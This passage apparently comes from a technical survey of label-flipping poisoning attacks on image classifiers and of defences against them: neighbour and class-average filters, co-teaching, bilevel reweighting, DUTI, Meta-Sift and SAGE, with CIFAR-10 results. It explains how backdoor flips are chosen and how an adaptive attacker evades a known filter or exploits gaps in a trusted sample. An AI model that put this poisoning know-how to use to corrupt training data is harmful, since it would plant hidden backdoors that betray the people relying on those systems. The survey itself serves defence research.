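| DINOv2, small | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, large | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Trained on clean labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

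This happens because training changes the features until they fit the false labels. Once a network has learned to call a particular dog a cat, it represents that dog much like a cat. The dog's neighbours are then cats labelled "cat", so the test does not flag the dog's false label. Jha and colleagues had already plotted the features of FLIP's flipped examples and found them merging with those of the target class. DINOv2 is trained without the dataset's labels, so flipping them cannot change its features.

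The model trained on clean labels is a control, since a defender who had clean labels would not need a filter. It shows that features from an ordinary classifier are very good for finding wrong labels unless the classifier was trained on the flipped labels.

The loss test also has this problem, though a little less. On dog→cat it had an AUPRC of 0.10 in the model trained on the flipped labels, twice that of the nearest-neighbour test in the same model. But to catch 90% of the flips with it, a defender would have to delete 29,393 correctly labelled images, more than half of the dataset. With the trimmed class-average test on the small DINOv2, the defender would delete 2,082. For truck→deer, the figures are 14,382 and 69.

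A frozen encoder does not help every filter. Activation clustering looks for a separate cluster within a class and does not compare images with their labels. For the dog→cat attack, its AUROC within the cat class was 0.903 with the model trained on the flipped labels but only 0.122 with DINOv2. Dey and Islam explain that a model that has learned the backdoor separates the flipped images from the others, while DINOv2 has no backdoor by which to detect them.

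### Models retrained on the filtered data

Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious images and retrained the network. They counted the images whose neighbours mostly had other labels and deleted that many, starting with the highest scores on the trimmed class-average test. For comparison, they deleted 20% of every class using SPECTRE, which looks for outliers in the features of a model trained on the suspect data. The table gives averages over three training runs.

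| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| truck→deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| truck→deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| truck→deer, class averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| dog→cat, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| dog→cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| dog→cat, class averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

In the truck→deer attack, the class-average test removed the backdoor and brought accuracy to within half a percentage point of a model trained on clean labels. In the dog→cat attack, the retrained model still classified about a quarter of the dogs with the trigger as cats, although a model trained on clean labels makes some of these mistakes too.

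SPECTRE is a serious competitor to the class-average test. When Jha and colleagues tested three defences against FLIP, only SPECTRE worked, while activation clustering and spectral signatures almost completely failed. But to catch 90% of the flips in the truck→deer attack, SPECTRE had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled images, compared with 8,630 for activation clustering, 11,145 for spectral signatures and 69 for the class-average test on DINOv2. SPECTRE's high number of deletions is probably not due to a bad implementation, because Dey and Islam's version came close to the published result for that attack.

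When dog images were relabelled as cats, neither SPECTRE nor spectral signatures caught 90% of the flips, even after deleting half of every class. Much of the unnecessary deletion happens because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. When Dey and Islam restricted SPECTRE to the cat class, it caught 83% of the flips and also removed 1,739 correctly labelled images, a result roughly competitive with that of their own method.

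The frozen encoder is also faster. Processing the whole dataset took about 8% as long as training the network once. SPECTRE first requires a network trained on the suspect labels, so the defender has to train twice.

### When a better score leaves a worse model

Researchers usually compare filters by how well they detect flips, but Dey and Islam found that this can lead a defender to choose the wrong filter. The table compares five tests on dog→cat, each using the small DINOv2 and deleting 2,728 images. The similarity version of the neighbour test compares how close an image is to neighbours with its own label with how close it is to neighbours with the best competing label.

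| Test | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Neighbours, similarity version | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Class averages, trimmed | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

A defender who chose a test by AUROC would pick the similarity version of the neighbour test, which leaves an attack success rate more than twice as high as either class-average test does. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but the defender deletes only the examples at the top. AUPRC is a better guide, since both class-average tests score well ahead of the others on it. But confident learning and the basic neighbour test have almost the same AUPRC, and their attack success rates differ by 14 points, so attack success also depends on which flips a test catches.

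Dey and Islam also point to smaller reversals, such as the trimmed test detecting more flips than the untrimmed one but leaving a slightly worse model. These are weaker evidence, because the attack success rate with the trimmed test had a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three training runs, and a gap of about three points could be chance.

### An attacker who knows the test

In the tests so far, the attacker did not take the defence into account. Dey and Islam next gave the attacker the defender's encoder and scoring code. The attacker ruled out every flip that would score above a chosen limit, then made the remaining flips that FLIP rated highest.

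The class-average test had done best until then, but it was easier to evade than the neighbour test. When an attacker relabelled dogs as cats and chose the flips to evade the class-average test, it caught only 1.4% of them, while the neighbour test caught 58.5%. With equally strict limits, the attacker could find 579 flips that passed the class-average test but only five that passed the neighbour test. A flipped image passes the neighbour test only if enough of its neighbours already have the false label, and few images have such neighbours.

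The difference was much smaller in the retrained models. In these experiments the defender deleted 5% of the data.

| Test the attacker evades | Attack success after deletion by class averages | Attack success after deletion by neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| Neighbours | 15.8% | 13.8% |

Deletion lowered attack success by only 4 to 5 points. Most of the fall from the original 94.7% came earlier, when the attacker gave up the flips that most strengthened the backdoor in order to stay hidden. Ordinary FLIP still had a success rate of 24.3% after deletion by class averages, so this attacker gained nothing by adapting to that test. An attacker who reran FLIP's optimisation with the limit in place might gain something, but Dey and Islam's attacker kept the false labels FLIP had already assigned.

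Dey and Islam also conclude from this experiment that catching more flips eventually stops helping. Against the attacker who evaded the class-average test, the neighbour test caught 45.0% of the flips and the class-average test caught 28.4%, but attack success differed by only two points, which is within the variation between training runs. Three runs are too few to show that catching the extra flips made no difference, so this is the least certain of their warnings.

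### Flips that look ordinary to their neighbours

An attacker can hide more flipped labels between some pairs of classes than others. For each ordered pair, Dey and Islam counted the images that could take the false label without most of their neighbours disagreeing. If 12 of a dog image's 20 nearest neighbours are labelled "cat", relabelling it "cat" leaves 8 neighbours that disagree. Its neighbour score is then 8/20 = 0.4, so it counts as an ordinary-looking flip.

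Of the 5,000 dogs, 265 could pass as cats in this way, the highest count for any pair. The count was 82 for cat→dog, 72 for car→truck and zero for truck→deer. After deletion by class averages, attack success was 0.2% for truck→deer and 24.3–24.6% for the other three. The filter therefore removed the one attack with a count of zero and only weakened the others, but the size of the count did not predict how much of an attack would survive.

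This pattern rests on a single pair with a count of zero. Another 28 of the 90 possible pairs have a count of zero, but Dey and Islam did not train models for them. Defenders can make little direct use of the count, because calculating it requires clean labels. It can also understate the attacker's options, since several flips close together make one another look ordinary.

All these results come from one dataset, one network, one trigger and one flip budget, with four pairs of classes. The choice of CIFAR-10 probably favours the frozen encoder. A nearest-neighbour classifier using DINOv2's features labels 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without any further training. The encoder might not place similar medical scans or satellite images close together, because they may look unlike anything it has learned from. Dey and Islam tested only the deletion of suspicious images, and suggest that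 relabelling or down-weighting them might work better.

### Selecting examples during training

A defender can also apply the loss test while the model is still learning. Because deep networks memorise exceptions late, a wrong label often has a high loss early in training. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, use this to train two networks side by side:

1. Give both networks the same small batch of examples.
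2. Have each network pick the examples on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Train each network on the examples the other one picked.
4. Repeat, gradually keeping a smaller share of each batch.

In the T-th pass through the data, the share kept is

R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1),

where τ is the assumed share of wrong labels. If τ is 20%, the networks keep 90% of each batch in the fifth pass and 80% from the tenth onwards. A single network that picked its own examples would keep reinforcing its mistakes. Two networks with different starting parameters make somewhat different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's.

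Han and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with random flips. When half the labels were wrong and spread evenly over the other classes, the method raised accuracy from 48.9% to 74.0%. When 45% were wrong and each class's flipped labels all went to one other class, it raised accuracy from 49.5% to 72.6%.

These tests assumed that the defender knew the share of wrong labels. On handwritten digits with 45% of labels flipped, accuracy was 87.6% when τ matched the true share, 66.7% when τ was half the true share and 69.5% when it was 1.5 times the true share. Accuracy was highest, at 97.9%, when τ was 1.25 times the true share.

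Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to clean the data before training on it with co-teaching. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, this raised accuracy from 62.9% with co-teaching alone to 86.7%.

Later methods change how the networks select examples or what happens to the rejected ones. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes several, including JoCoR, which trains both networks with a joint loss, and FINE, which checks how well an example's features align with the main direction of its class. Many of the newer methods check the whole training set before every pass, which is slow for large datasets. DivideMix and others keep the rejected examples but ignore their labels, so the model can still learn from the images. According to *GAMR* (2026), this improves results considerably, but the quality of the feature space still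 limits how accurately these methods select examples.

Selecting examples by low loss is particularly risky for rare classes. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) examined co-teaching on skin images with 20% wrong labels. In the largest class, correctly labelled images had clearly lower losses than mislabelled ones. In two small classes, the correctly labelled images had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images in the dataset, so co-teaching tended to reject them. This kind of filter might therefore help an attacker who targets a rare class, as in Dahme's experiment with truck sounds.

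All these methods assume that wrong labels are harder to learn than correct ones. That is reasonable for scattered mistakes, but an attacker can give many similar examples the same false label, and a network learns that pattern easily. Dey and Islam's results show how badly a loss test can fail against such an attack when it uses a fully trained model. Dey and Islam did not try co-teaching, which measures losses earlier in training and might catch more of the flips.

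*Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (Singha, Bi and colleagues, 2024) tests selection against deliberate flips in a system that uses radar to recognise six hand gestures. The defence needs no trusted sample. It first learns features without using labels, which protects the features from the flips much as a frozen encoder does. Each recording's 250 nearest neighbours then vote on its label, and the defence selects recordings whose given label agrees well with the vote, using a separate threshold for each gesture. It uses these recordings, and pairs of similar ones with matching labels, to improve the features and train the classifier.

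Without the defence, accuracy fell to around 70% when 20% of labels were flipped at random. With the defence, accuracy stayed above 90% under every attack tested, even with 40% of labels flipped. On clean data, the defended system reached 98.8%, compared with 97.9% for a similar system without the defence.

The defended system stayed above 90% even with 80% random flips. When flips are spread evenly over five wrong gestures, each gets only 16% of the labels, so the correct gesture, with 20%, is still the most common label. Attacks that always changed one gesture into the same other gesture did more damage to the defended system, although random flips were the most harmful without the defence. Singha and colleagues' attackers chose which gestures to relabel but did not pick individual recordings to evade the neighbours' vote.

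## Bilevel filtering with a trusted sample

The filters in the previous section compare a label with other labels or with a model's predictions. A defender who has a trusted sample can also measure how a training example affects the model. If training on the example makes the model perform worse on the trusted sample, the example's label is suspect. RONI, the spam defence described earlier, applies this test to one email at a time by retraining the spam filter. Bilevel filtering applies it to the whole training set together, so in principle it can catch flips that do harm only in combination.

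The defender gives each of the n training examples a weight wᵢ of at least 0. With m trusted examples, the problem is:

- Outer: choose w₁, …, wₙ to minimise (1/m) Σⱼ loss(θ*(w); trusted example j).
- Inner: θ*(w) is the set of parameters that minimises Σᵢ wᵢ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

Bilevel filtering reverses the attacker's bilevel problem, which is to pick labels that raise the loss on correct examples. The defender instead weights the training examples to lower that loss. Researchers who design bilevel solvers call the defender's problem data hyper-cleaning and often use it to test their algorithms.

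A trusted sample is usually too small to train on directly. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018), a network trained only on 1,000 trusted CIFAR-10 images reached 46.6% accuracy. A network trained on the main dataset, with 40% of labels flipped at random, reached 68.0%. It reached 86.9% on the same data when the paper's bilevel method chose the weights of the training examples.

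### Looking one step ahead

As in the attacker's problem, testing each candidate means training a model, so Ren and colleagues look only one training step ahead. Let θ be the current parameters, gᵢ the gradient of training example i's loss, G the average gradient on the trusted sample, and α the step size. A weighted training step moves the parameters to

θ − α Σᵢ wᵢ gᵢ.

For a small step, the trusted loss changes by G times this movement, which is

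−α Σᵢ wᵢ (gᵢ·G).

Raising wᵢ therefore lowers the trusted loss if gᵢ·G is positive, meaning the example and the trusted sample push the parameters in broadly the same direction. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker uses the same kind of product but chooses flips that make it negative.

Ren and colleagues turn this into a training procedure:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of trusted ones.
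2. Compute gᵢ·G for every training example in the batch.
3. Replace negative values with zero and divide the rest by their sum. The results are the weights.
4. Take the real training step with these weights, then start again with a new batch.

The procedure takes about three times as long as ordinary training. It does not store each example's weight, so an example can count fully in one batch and not at all in a later one.

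A one-parameter logistic model shows how the weights work. It gives x a probability σ(θx) of being positive, and its loss has gradient (σ(θx) − y)x, where y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. At θ = 0 every probability is 0.5, so if the trusted sample is a single positive point at x = 1, its gradient is −0.5.

| Training example | Gradient | Product with −0.5 | Weight before rescaling |
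|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2, labelled positive (correct) | −1 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| x = 2, labelled negative (flipped) | +1 | −0.5 | 0 |

If a batch contains both examples, the two gradients cancel and ordinary training leaves θ unchanged. The weighted step uses only the correctly labelled example, so it raises θ, which is the right direction.

### Weights that work for the wrong reason

The improvement from 68.0% to 86.9% is weak evidence that the method finds flips, because Ren and colleagues also reached 86.1% with random weights, which were chosen without using the labels and were zero for about half of each batch. They suggest that random weights make it harder for the network to memorise individual examples, which is enough when the flips are scattered evenly over the classes.

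Their second test is closer to an attack, because all the false labels name the same class. With 40% of labels flipped and ten trusted images per class, ordinary training reached 59.5% accuracy, random weights 69.5% and the bilevel weights 86.7%. The trusted sample clearly matters here, but a simpler way of using it did almost as well. Stopping ordinary training early and then continuing it for a while on the 100 trusted images gave 85.2%.

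The bilevel method did have an advantage when the trusted sample was very small. With only 15 trusted images in total, its accuracy was about two points lower than with larger samples, while the simpler method lost much more. Adding trusted images beyond about 100 hardly helped the bilevel method.

### Learning a weight for each level of loss

*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) replaces the separate weights with a curve that maps an example's loss to its weight. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units represents the curve, so the outer problem has about 300 unknowns instead of one per example. Training again uses a one-step lookahead. If the gradients of examples with a loss near 2 tend to agree with the trusted sample's, the curve rises near 2, and otherwise it falls there.

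The curve can adapt to the data. When labels were flipped at random, it gave less weight to examples with a high loss, as co-teaching does by design. When labels were correct but class sizes were very unequal, it gave high-loss examples more weight, because they were often from rare classes. On a million clothing photographs with error-prone labels taken from sellers' descriptions, the weight first rose with the loss and then fell.

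The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 trusted images. "Fine-tuned" means ordinary training followed by further training on the trusted images. The network in the last row is smaller than those in the other rows.

| Random flips | Ordinary training | Fine-tuned | Ren and colleagues' method | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.7% | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| 40%, to any class | 68.1% | 80.5% | 86.9% | 89.3% |
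| 60%, to any class | 53.1% | 78.8% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| 40%, to two similar classes | 70.8% | 74.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |

Meta-Weight-Net lowers accuracy by about one point when the labels are clean. In the last row, it was less accurate than an older method called GLC, which reached 88.9% by using the trusted sample to estimate how often each class receives each false label.

The curve gives two examples with the same loss the same weight, even if one is a correctly labelled truck and the other is a flipped car. Flips like ALFA's could also keep a high weight, for the same reason they can pass a loss filter. *CMW-Net* (2022) presents a successor that takes classes into account. It also states that both methods need a trusted sample with balanced classes as well as clean labels.

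### Correcting labels instead of weighting them

Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, look for the smallest set of label changes that would make the trained model agree with the trusted examples. Their method, DUTI, minimises the sum of three terms:

- the loss on the trusted examples, which the defender can weight by how certain each label is
- the loss on the training examples with their new labels, so that the corrected dataset is consistent with the model
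- γ times the amount of change to the labels, where a larger γ allows fewer changes.

The inner problem is to train the model on the new labels. DUTI starts with the largest γ that allows any change, then repeatedly halves γ until it has flagged more examples than an expert is willing to check. Examples flagged earlier rank higher, and each comes with a proposed label.

DUTI also works for regression. In the earlier five-point example, a false last value of −5 instead of 5 turned the fitted line from y = x into y = 4 − x. Suppose the defender has one trusted point at x = 6 with the value 6. The fitted line predicts −2 there, so the prediction has to rise by 8. For these inputs, the prediction at x = 6 is

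−0.4y₁ − 0.1y₂ + 0.2y₃ + 0.5y₄ + 0.8y₅.

The last value has the largest coefficient, so adjusting it alone requires the smallest total change. It has to rise by 8/0.8 = 10, from −5 to its true value of 5. Changing only the fourth value would require a rise of 16.

The choice of trusted points matters. If a trusted point were at x = 3, raising any one of the five values by 10 would fit it equally well, because the prediction there is the plain average of the five. The defender would then have to rely on the second term, which favours the correction that leaves all five points on a line.

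That second term cannot help when the false labels are consistent with each other, and an attacker can make them consistent by flipping a whole group. Zhang, Zhu and Wright illustrate this with an invented hiring dataset in which employers had rejected well-educated students from one background. No label looks out of place, because similar students have similar labels. With two trusted examples, DUTI flagged the biased decisions.

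DUTI requires a model whose training problem has a single solution, and the experiments used kernel methods related to the RBF SVM. The classifier has one parameter for each combination of training example and class. For CIFAR-10, it would have 500,000 parameters, and the exact calculation would involve a matrix with 250 billion entries.

### The cost of an exact outer gradient

The same matrix appears in any exact solution. At the end of inner training, the weighted gradients add up to zero. If wᵢ then rises slightly, the best parameters move by −H⁻¹gᵢ for each unit of weight, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. The trusted loss changes at the rate

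−G·H⁻¹gᵢ.

The one-step rule uses −αG·gᵢ, which amounts to replacing H⁻¹ with a constant. The rule ignores that the loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others, and that later training steps may undo the first.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *QNBO*, identify two expensive parts: finding the inner solution and applying H⁻¹. For the first, solvers usually take a few training steps from the previous solution, which remains close to the new one if the weights have changed little. There are several ways to reduce the cost of the second:

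- **Solve for one vector.** The defender never needs the whole of H⁻¹, only u = H⁻¹G, which is the same for every training example. Software can multiply H by a vector without storing H, and repeated multiplications give an increasingly accurate u. The score of each example is then gᵢ·u.
- **Estimate the curvature from training.** Suppose a parameter moves from 1.0 to 0.8 and its gradient falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The curvature is about 0.4/0.2 = 2, so its inverse is 0.5. Quasi-Newton methods build up an estimate of H⁻¹ from many such observations. Reusing those made during training is cheap but can give a wrong answer for G, because training may have moved in other directions. QNBO can make extra observations for that direction, at additional cost.
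- **Avoid second derivatives.** The solver adjusts w and θ together to minimise the trusted loss plus a penalty, λ times the gap between the current training loss and the lowest one possible with the same weights. This takes only ordinary gradients. In one such method, F²SA, the error in the outer gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/λ.

Fang and colleagues report that QNBO performed as well as or better than competing solvers on tasks that included data hyper-cleaning. Their analysis assumes that the inner problem has one solution, which is generally false for deep networks. *Superquantile–Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where many sets of parameters fit the training data equally well. The same weighting of the training examples can then give different trusted losses, depending on which set of parameters training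 finds. The paper's method scores each weighting by its worst solution, but the bound on the method's running time grows exponentially with the dimension of the solution set.

### Overfitting the trusted sample

Weights also have less effect on a network that can fit every label. A flipped example with a weight of 0.01 still contributes to the loss, and the network may fit it with enough training. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 proof that many weighting schemes may do no better than ordinary training for this reason. The proof assumes that every weight stays above zero, so a defence can avoid this problem by setting the weights of flipped examples to zero and keeping them there.

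Zhang, Holtz and colleagues proved that a bilevel method with stored weights does this for a while. Their proof covers very wide networks and two well-separated classes, and describes three phases:

1. The weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1 and those of mislabelled ones fall to 0.
2. The weights stay there while the model learns to fit the trusted sample.
3. Once the loss on the trusted sample is close to zero, the weights start to drift, and mislabelled examples can regain influence.

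The third phase occurs because the evidence against a flip is proportional to the remaining error on the trusted sample. In the one-parameter example, the flipped point's product is −0.5 when θ = 0. When θ reaches 3, the trusted point's gradient has shrunk from −0.5 to −0.05, and the product has shrunk to about −0.09. The sign is still right here, but in a large network approximation errors can outweigh a signal this small.

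Experiments on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 trusted images show a similar decline for Meta-Weight-Net:

| Random flips | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, to any class | 91.2% | 85.8% |
| 50%, to any class | 85.6% | 74.5% |
| 40%, to one similar class | 88.6% | 77.8% |

The same paper lists 78.2% for ordinary training with 50% flips, so by the end of training the defence did worse than no defence. Finding the best point to stop requires correct labels that the method has not already used. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, saw no decline with their method and found early stopping unnecessary. Training length may explain part of the difference for Meta-Weight-Net, since Shu and colleagues trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data and Zhang, Holtz and colleagues for at least 100.

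Zhang, Holtz and colleagues propose replacing the bilevel problem with a rule that raises an example's weight when its features are more similar to those of trusted examples with the same label than to those of trusted examples from any other class. This is close to the class-average test in the previous section, but the attacker cannot move the averages. The method reached 92.3%, 87.0% and 90.6% in the three settings above. However, the features still come from a network that is learning from the suspect labels, the weakness that Dey and Islam's tests exposed.

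### Mistakes in the trusted sample

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the trusted sample contains false labels. They flipped 20% of CIFAR-10's training labels at random and gave Meta-Weight-Net 100 trusted images. Accuracy was 91.18% when all 100 labels were correct and 81.84% when 20 were wrong. Without a defence it was 69.99%, so the contaminated sample still provided over half of the clean sample's improvement.

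Other kinds of defence were far more sensitive to poisoned data in the trusted sample. One detector of backdoor images found 99.95% of the poisoned images when its sample of 100 was clean, but only 3.11% when the sample contained a single poisoned image.

A sample with 20 wrong labels in 100 is no cleaner than the training set in this experiment, so a defender could get one by picking 100 training images at random without checking their labels. Meta-Weight-Net probably still helped because random errors partly cancel. If two of ten identical trusted points in the one-parameter example had false labels, G would shrink from −0.5 to −0.3, but every product would keep its sign.

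An attacker who can alter the trusted sample would concentrate the errors in one class rather than spread them evenly. If five of the 100 trusted examples are trucks, relabelling three of them as cars mislabels most of the trucks but leaves 97 labels correct. The method could then give weight to trucks with flipped labels and reject correctly labelled ones. Zeng and colleagues did not test this attack.

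Careful checking removes most flips but not all. Zeng and colleagues had professional annotators inspect 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them with flipped labels. The annotators caught 91.67% of the flips. They also rejected about 9% of clean images across the study, so roughly 1% of the images they accepted would still have had false labels. Harder images, such as similar species of snake, would presumably leave more. (The next section covers Zeng and colleagues' method for selecting a clean sample automatically.)

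### Verified examples of both kinds

Checking a sample also turns up poisoned examples, which the methods above throw away. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, use them as evidence. Their default sample has 20 clean images, two from each CIFAR-10 class, and two poisoned ones. A separate network, trained on a different dataset, turns each image into a feature vector. SAGE then scores a training image i by its similarity to the verified images:

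score = Σ over poisoned j of exp(τ sᵢⱼ) / Σ over all verified j of exp(τ sᵢⱼ),

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity and τ sets how strongly the closest images dominate. SAGE deletes the image if the score is at least 0.5. It is not a bilevel method, and it fits nothing to the 22 verified images, so it cannot overfit them in the usual sense.

Suppose τ is 13, roughly its value in one of the paper's tests, and an image has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the 20 clean images. If its similarity to each of the two poisoned images is 0.8, its score is 0.83 and SAGE deletes the image. If that similarity is 0.6 instead, the score is 0.27 and SAGE keeps the image.

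Han and colleagues tested SAGE on attacks that alter images and leave the labels correct. Against three attacks aimed at a single test image, SAGE found on average at least 480 of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and deleted fewer than 1,000 images in total. These attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. Four backdoor attacks were harder to stop. Filtering reduced their success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. When the verified clean images were unbalanced across classes, SAGE deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

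These results do not apply to label flips, because the score ignores the training example's label. A truck labelled "truck" and the same photograph labelled "deer" get identical scores. SAGE could find flips only if the attacker concentrated them among similar images, and it would then also delete the correctly labelled images in that group. Comparing each example only with verified ones that have the same label might fix this, but Han and colleagues did not try it. They also leave testing adaptive attackers and mistakes in the verified sample to future work.

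### What the trusted sample leaves out

A bilevel filter can assess a training example only by its effect on the model's loss on the trusted sample. For example, suppose a logistic model has two features and both parameters at 0, and a point is truly positive if its features add up to more than 0. The only trusted point is (1, 0), which is positive and has a loss gradient of (−0.5, 0). A training point at (0, 2) has a gradient only in the second direction, so its dot product with the trusted gradient is zero. Ren and colleagues' rule therefore gives the point no weight, whether its label is true or false, and the model learns nothing from it about the second feature.

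Rare groups are the most likely to suffer from this. Trucks made up less than 3% of Dahme's traffic recordings, so a random trusted sample of 100 clips would contain fewer than three trucks on average, and about one such sample in twenty would contain none. Balancing the classes would ensure that trucks are included, but a rare type of truck could still be missing, and the defender may not know that the type exists.

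An attacker can also exploit the gap. In the two-feature example, the point (−1, 3) is positive:

| Label on (−1, 3) | Gradient | Product with (−0.5, 0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (correct) | (0.5, −1.5) | −0.25 | Rejected |
| Negative (flipped) | (−0.5, 1.5) | +0.25 | Kept |

The filter keeps the flipped example because training on it improves the prediction for the trusted point, even though it also gives the second feature's weight the wrong sign. Adding a second trusted point at (0, 1) changes the average trusted gradient to (−0.25, −0.25), which reverses both of the filter's decisions.

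The accuracy figures for Ren and colleagues' method and Meta-Weight-Net come from tests with random flips. Some experiments restricted the false labels to certain classes, but none selected individual examples to do harm or to pass the filter. To find flips like the one at (−1, 3), an attacker would have to know the trusted sample or guess what it lacks. A defender can make that harder by keeping the sample secret and replacing it from time to time, though each replacement requires paying for more checked labels.

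## Bilevel filtering and training without a trusted sample

Many defences need a trusted sample, but a defender has none to start with if an attacker may have reached every source of the data. Han and colleagues list required sample sizes for CIFAR-10 ranging from 100 to 10,000 images. The defender can check labels by hand, use software to pick examples that are probably clean, or use a training method that needs no trusted sample.

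### Picking clean examples by hand or by software

Picking a trusted sample is easier than finding every flipped label. The sample can be a small part of the dataset, so the defender can skip any doubtful example, but nearly all the chosen labels must be correct.

Zeng and colleagues tested five automated methods on CIFAR-10 after relabelling 1,000 cats as dogs, which made 16.7% of the "dog" labels false. Each method chose 100 images from every class. The table shows how many of each method's 100 "dog" images had correct labels, and the method's computing time on one graphics processor. Meta-Sift is their own method, described below.

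| Method | Correct "dog" labels | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 83.3% | – |
| Distance to the class's average image | 92% | 0.2 |
| Distance to a typical image reconstructed from a trained model | 93.3% | 95 |
| Spectral signatures | 82.7% | 90 |
| Self-influence | 72.0% | 421 |
| Loss scan | 69.0% | 3.5 |
| Meta-Sift | 100% | 8.3 |

The loss scan did worse than random choice because it was designed for backdoors. Networks quickly learn images that contain a trigger, so the scan treats a low loss early in training as a sign of poisoning and keeps images with a high loss. Images with flipped labels usually have a high loss, so the scan kept them. When 20% of all labels were flipped at random, about 90% of the images it chose had false labels. Ranking the images in the opposite order would probably have worked well, but a defender who does not know the type of attack cannot tell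 which order to use.

Self-influence, which measures how strongly an example affects the model's loss on that same example, probably failed for the same reason. Selection by distance to the average image worked well here, but on a dataset of faces it picked more examples with flipped labels than random selection did.

Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 annotators from three labelling companies to inspect 16 datasets, each with a different attack. Three annotators inspected each dataset. Inspection would cut the share of false labels in the label-flip dataset from 10% to about 1%.

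Zeng and colleagues conclude that neither people nor the existing automated methods are precise enough. This seems too strong for human inspection of label flips, because the conclusion relies mostly on backdoor defences, which need an almost perfectly clean sample. Meta-Weight-Net, which is meant for false labels, tolerates far more errors. The stronger objection to human inspection is that someone has to look at every image.

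### Meta-Sift's bilevel split

A model trained on clean examples should do badly on flipped ones. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the split of the data where a model trained on one part has the highest loss on the other. If B is the part used for training, the problem is:

- Outer: choose B to maximise Σ loss(θ*(B); zᵢ), summed over the examples zᵢ outside B.
- Inner: θ*(B) is the set of parameters that minimises Σ loss(θ; zⱼ), summed over the examples zⱼ in B.

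B must contain equal numbers of examples from each class and at least a fraction 1 − ε of the whole dataset, where ε is an upper limit on the fraction of poisoned examples. Zeng and colleagues set ε to 0.5 because they assume that most examples are clean.

If a model trained on clean images gives the true class of a new image a probability of 95%, a correctly labelled image outside B adds −log 0.95 ≈ 0.05 to the outer sum. A flip whose false label gets a probability of 5% adds −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0. Moving flips out of B therefore raises the sum far more than moving clean images out. B also needs a minimum size, because a model trained on almost nothing has a high loss on everything, and the best split could otherwise leave B nearly empty.

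Testing every split would mean training a model for each one. Zeng and colleagues instead give each example a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it belongs fully to the training part:

- Outer: maximise Σ (1 − vᵢ) loss(θ*(v); zᵢ).
- Inner: θ*(v) minimises Σ vᵢ loss(θ; zᵢ).

A small network with 100 hidden units computes each weight from the example's loss, as in Meta-Weight-Net. The difference is in the outer problem. Meta-Weight-Net lowers the loss on trusted examples, while Meta-Sift raises the loss on the examples it has given low weights. The procedure is:

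1. Train the model on the whole dataset for one pass, with every weight at 1.
2. Virtual update: take a trial training step on a batch, using the current weights.
3. Gradient sampling: use small auxiliary networks to select which of the model's last layers to include in the next calculation, which saves time.
4. Weight update: adjust the weight network to raise the outer sum, as measured with the trial model.
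5. Actual update: return to the model from before the trial step and take a real step with the new weights.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until every batch has been used once.

(The printed formula for step 4 lowers the outer sum instead of raising it, presumably because of a sign error.) Nothing in these steps enforces the minimum size of B, but most examples still have high weights at the end because the weights start near 1 and training stops after one pass.

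Zeng and colleagues run the procedure five times. They randomly crop, rotate, mirror and blur the images before each resulting model assigns weights to them. They then average the five weights for each image and take the highest-ranked images in each class.

Averaging over several runs matters a great deal. In a test with a backdoor, a single run could select 1,550 images without including a poisoned one, while averaging five runs raised the number to 5,170 and ten runs to 5,330. When the images were left unaltered, only 280 could be selected.

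### Results on label flips

All 1,000 images that Meta-Sift chose from CIFAR-10 had correct labels, whether cats were relabelled as dogs or 20% of all labels were flipped at random. This held in all three repetitions and at flip rates from 2% to 40%. The chosen images were equally clean on datasets of traffic signs and faces and on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet.

The five runs took about 500 seconds in total on CIFAR-10. In the table, Meta-Sift was about 11 to 50 times faster than the methods that first train a full model, but slower than the other two. This is a smaller advantage than Zeng and colleagues claim when they call it orders of magnitude faster than existing methods.

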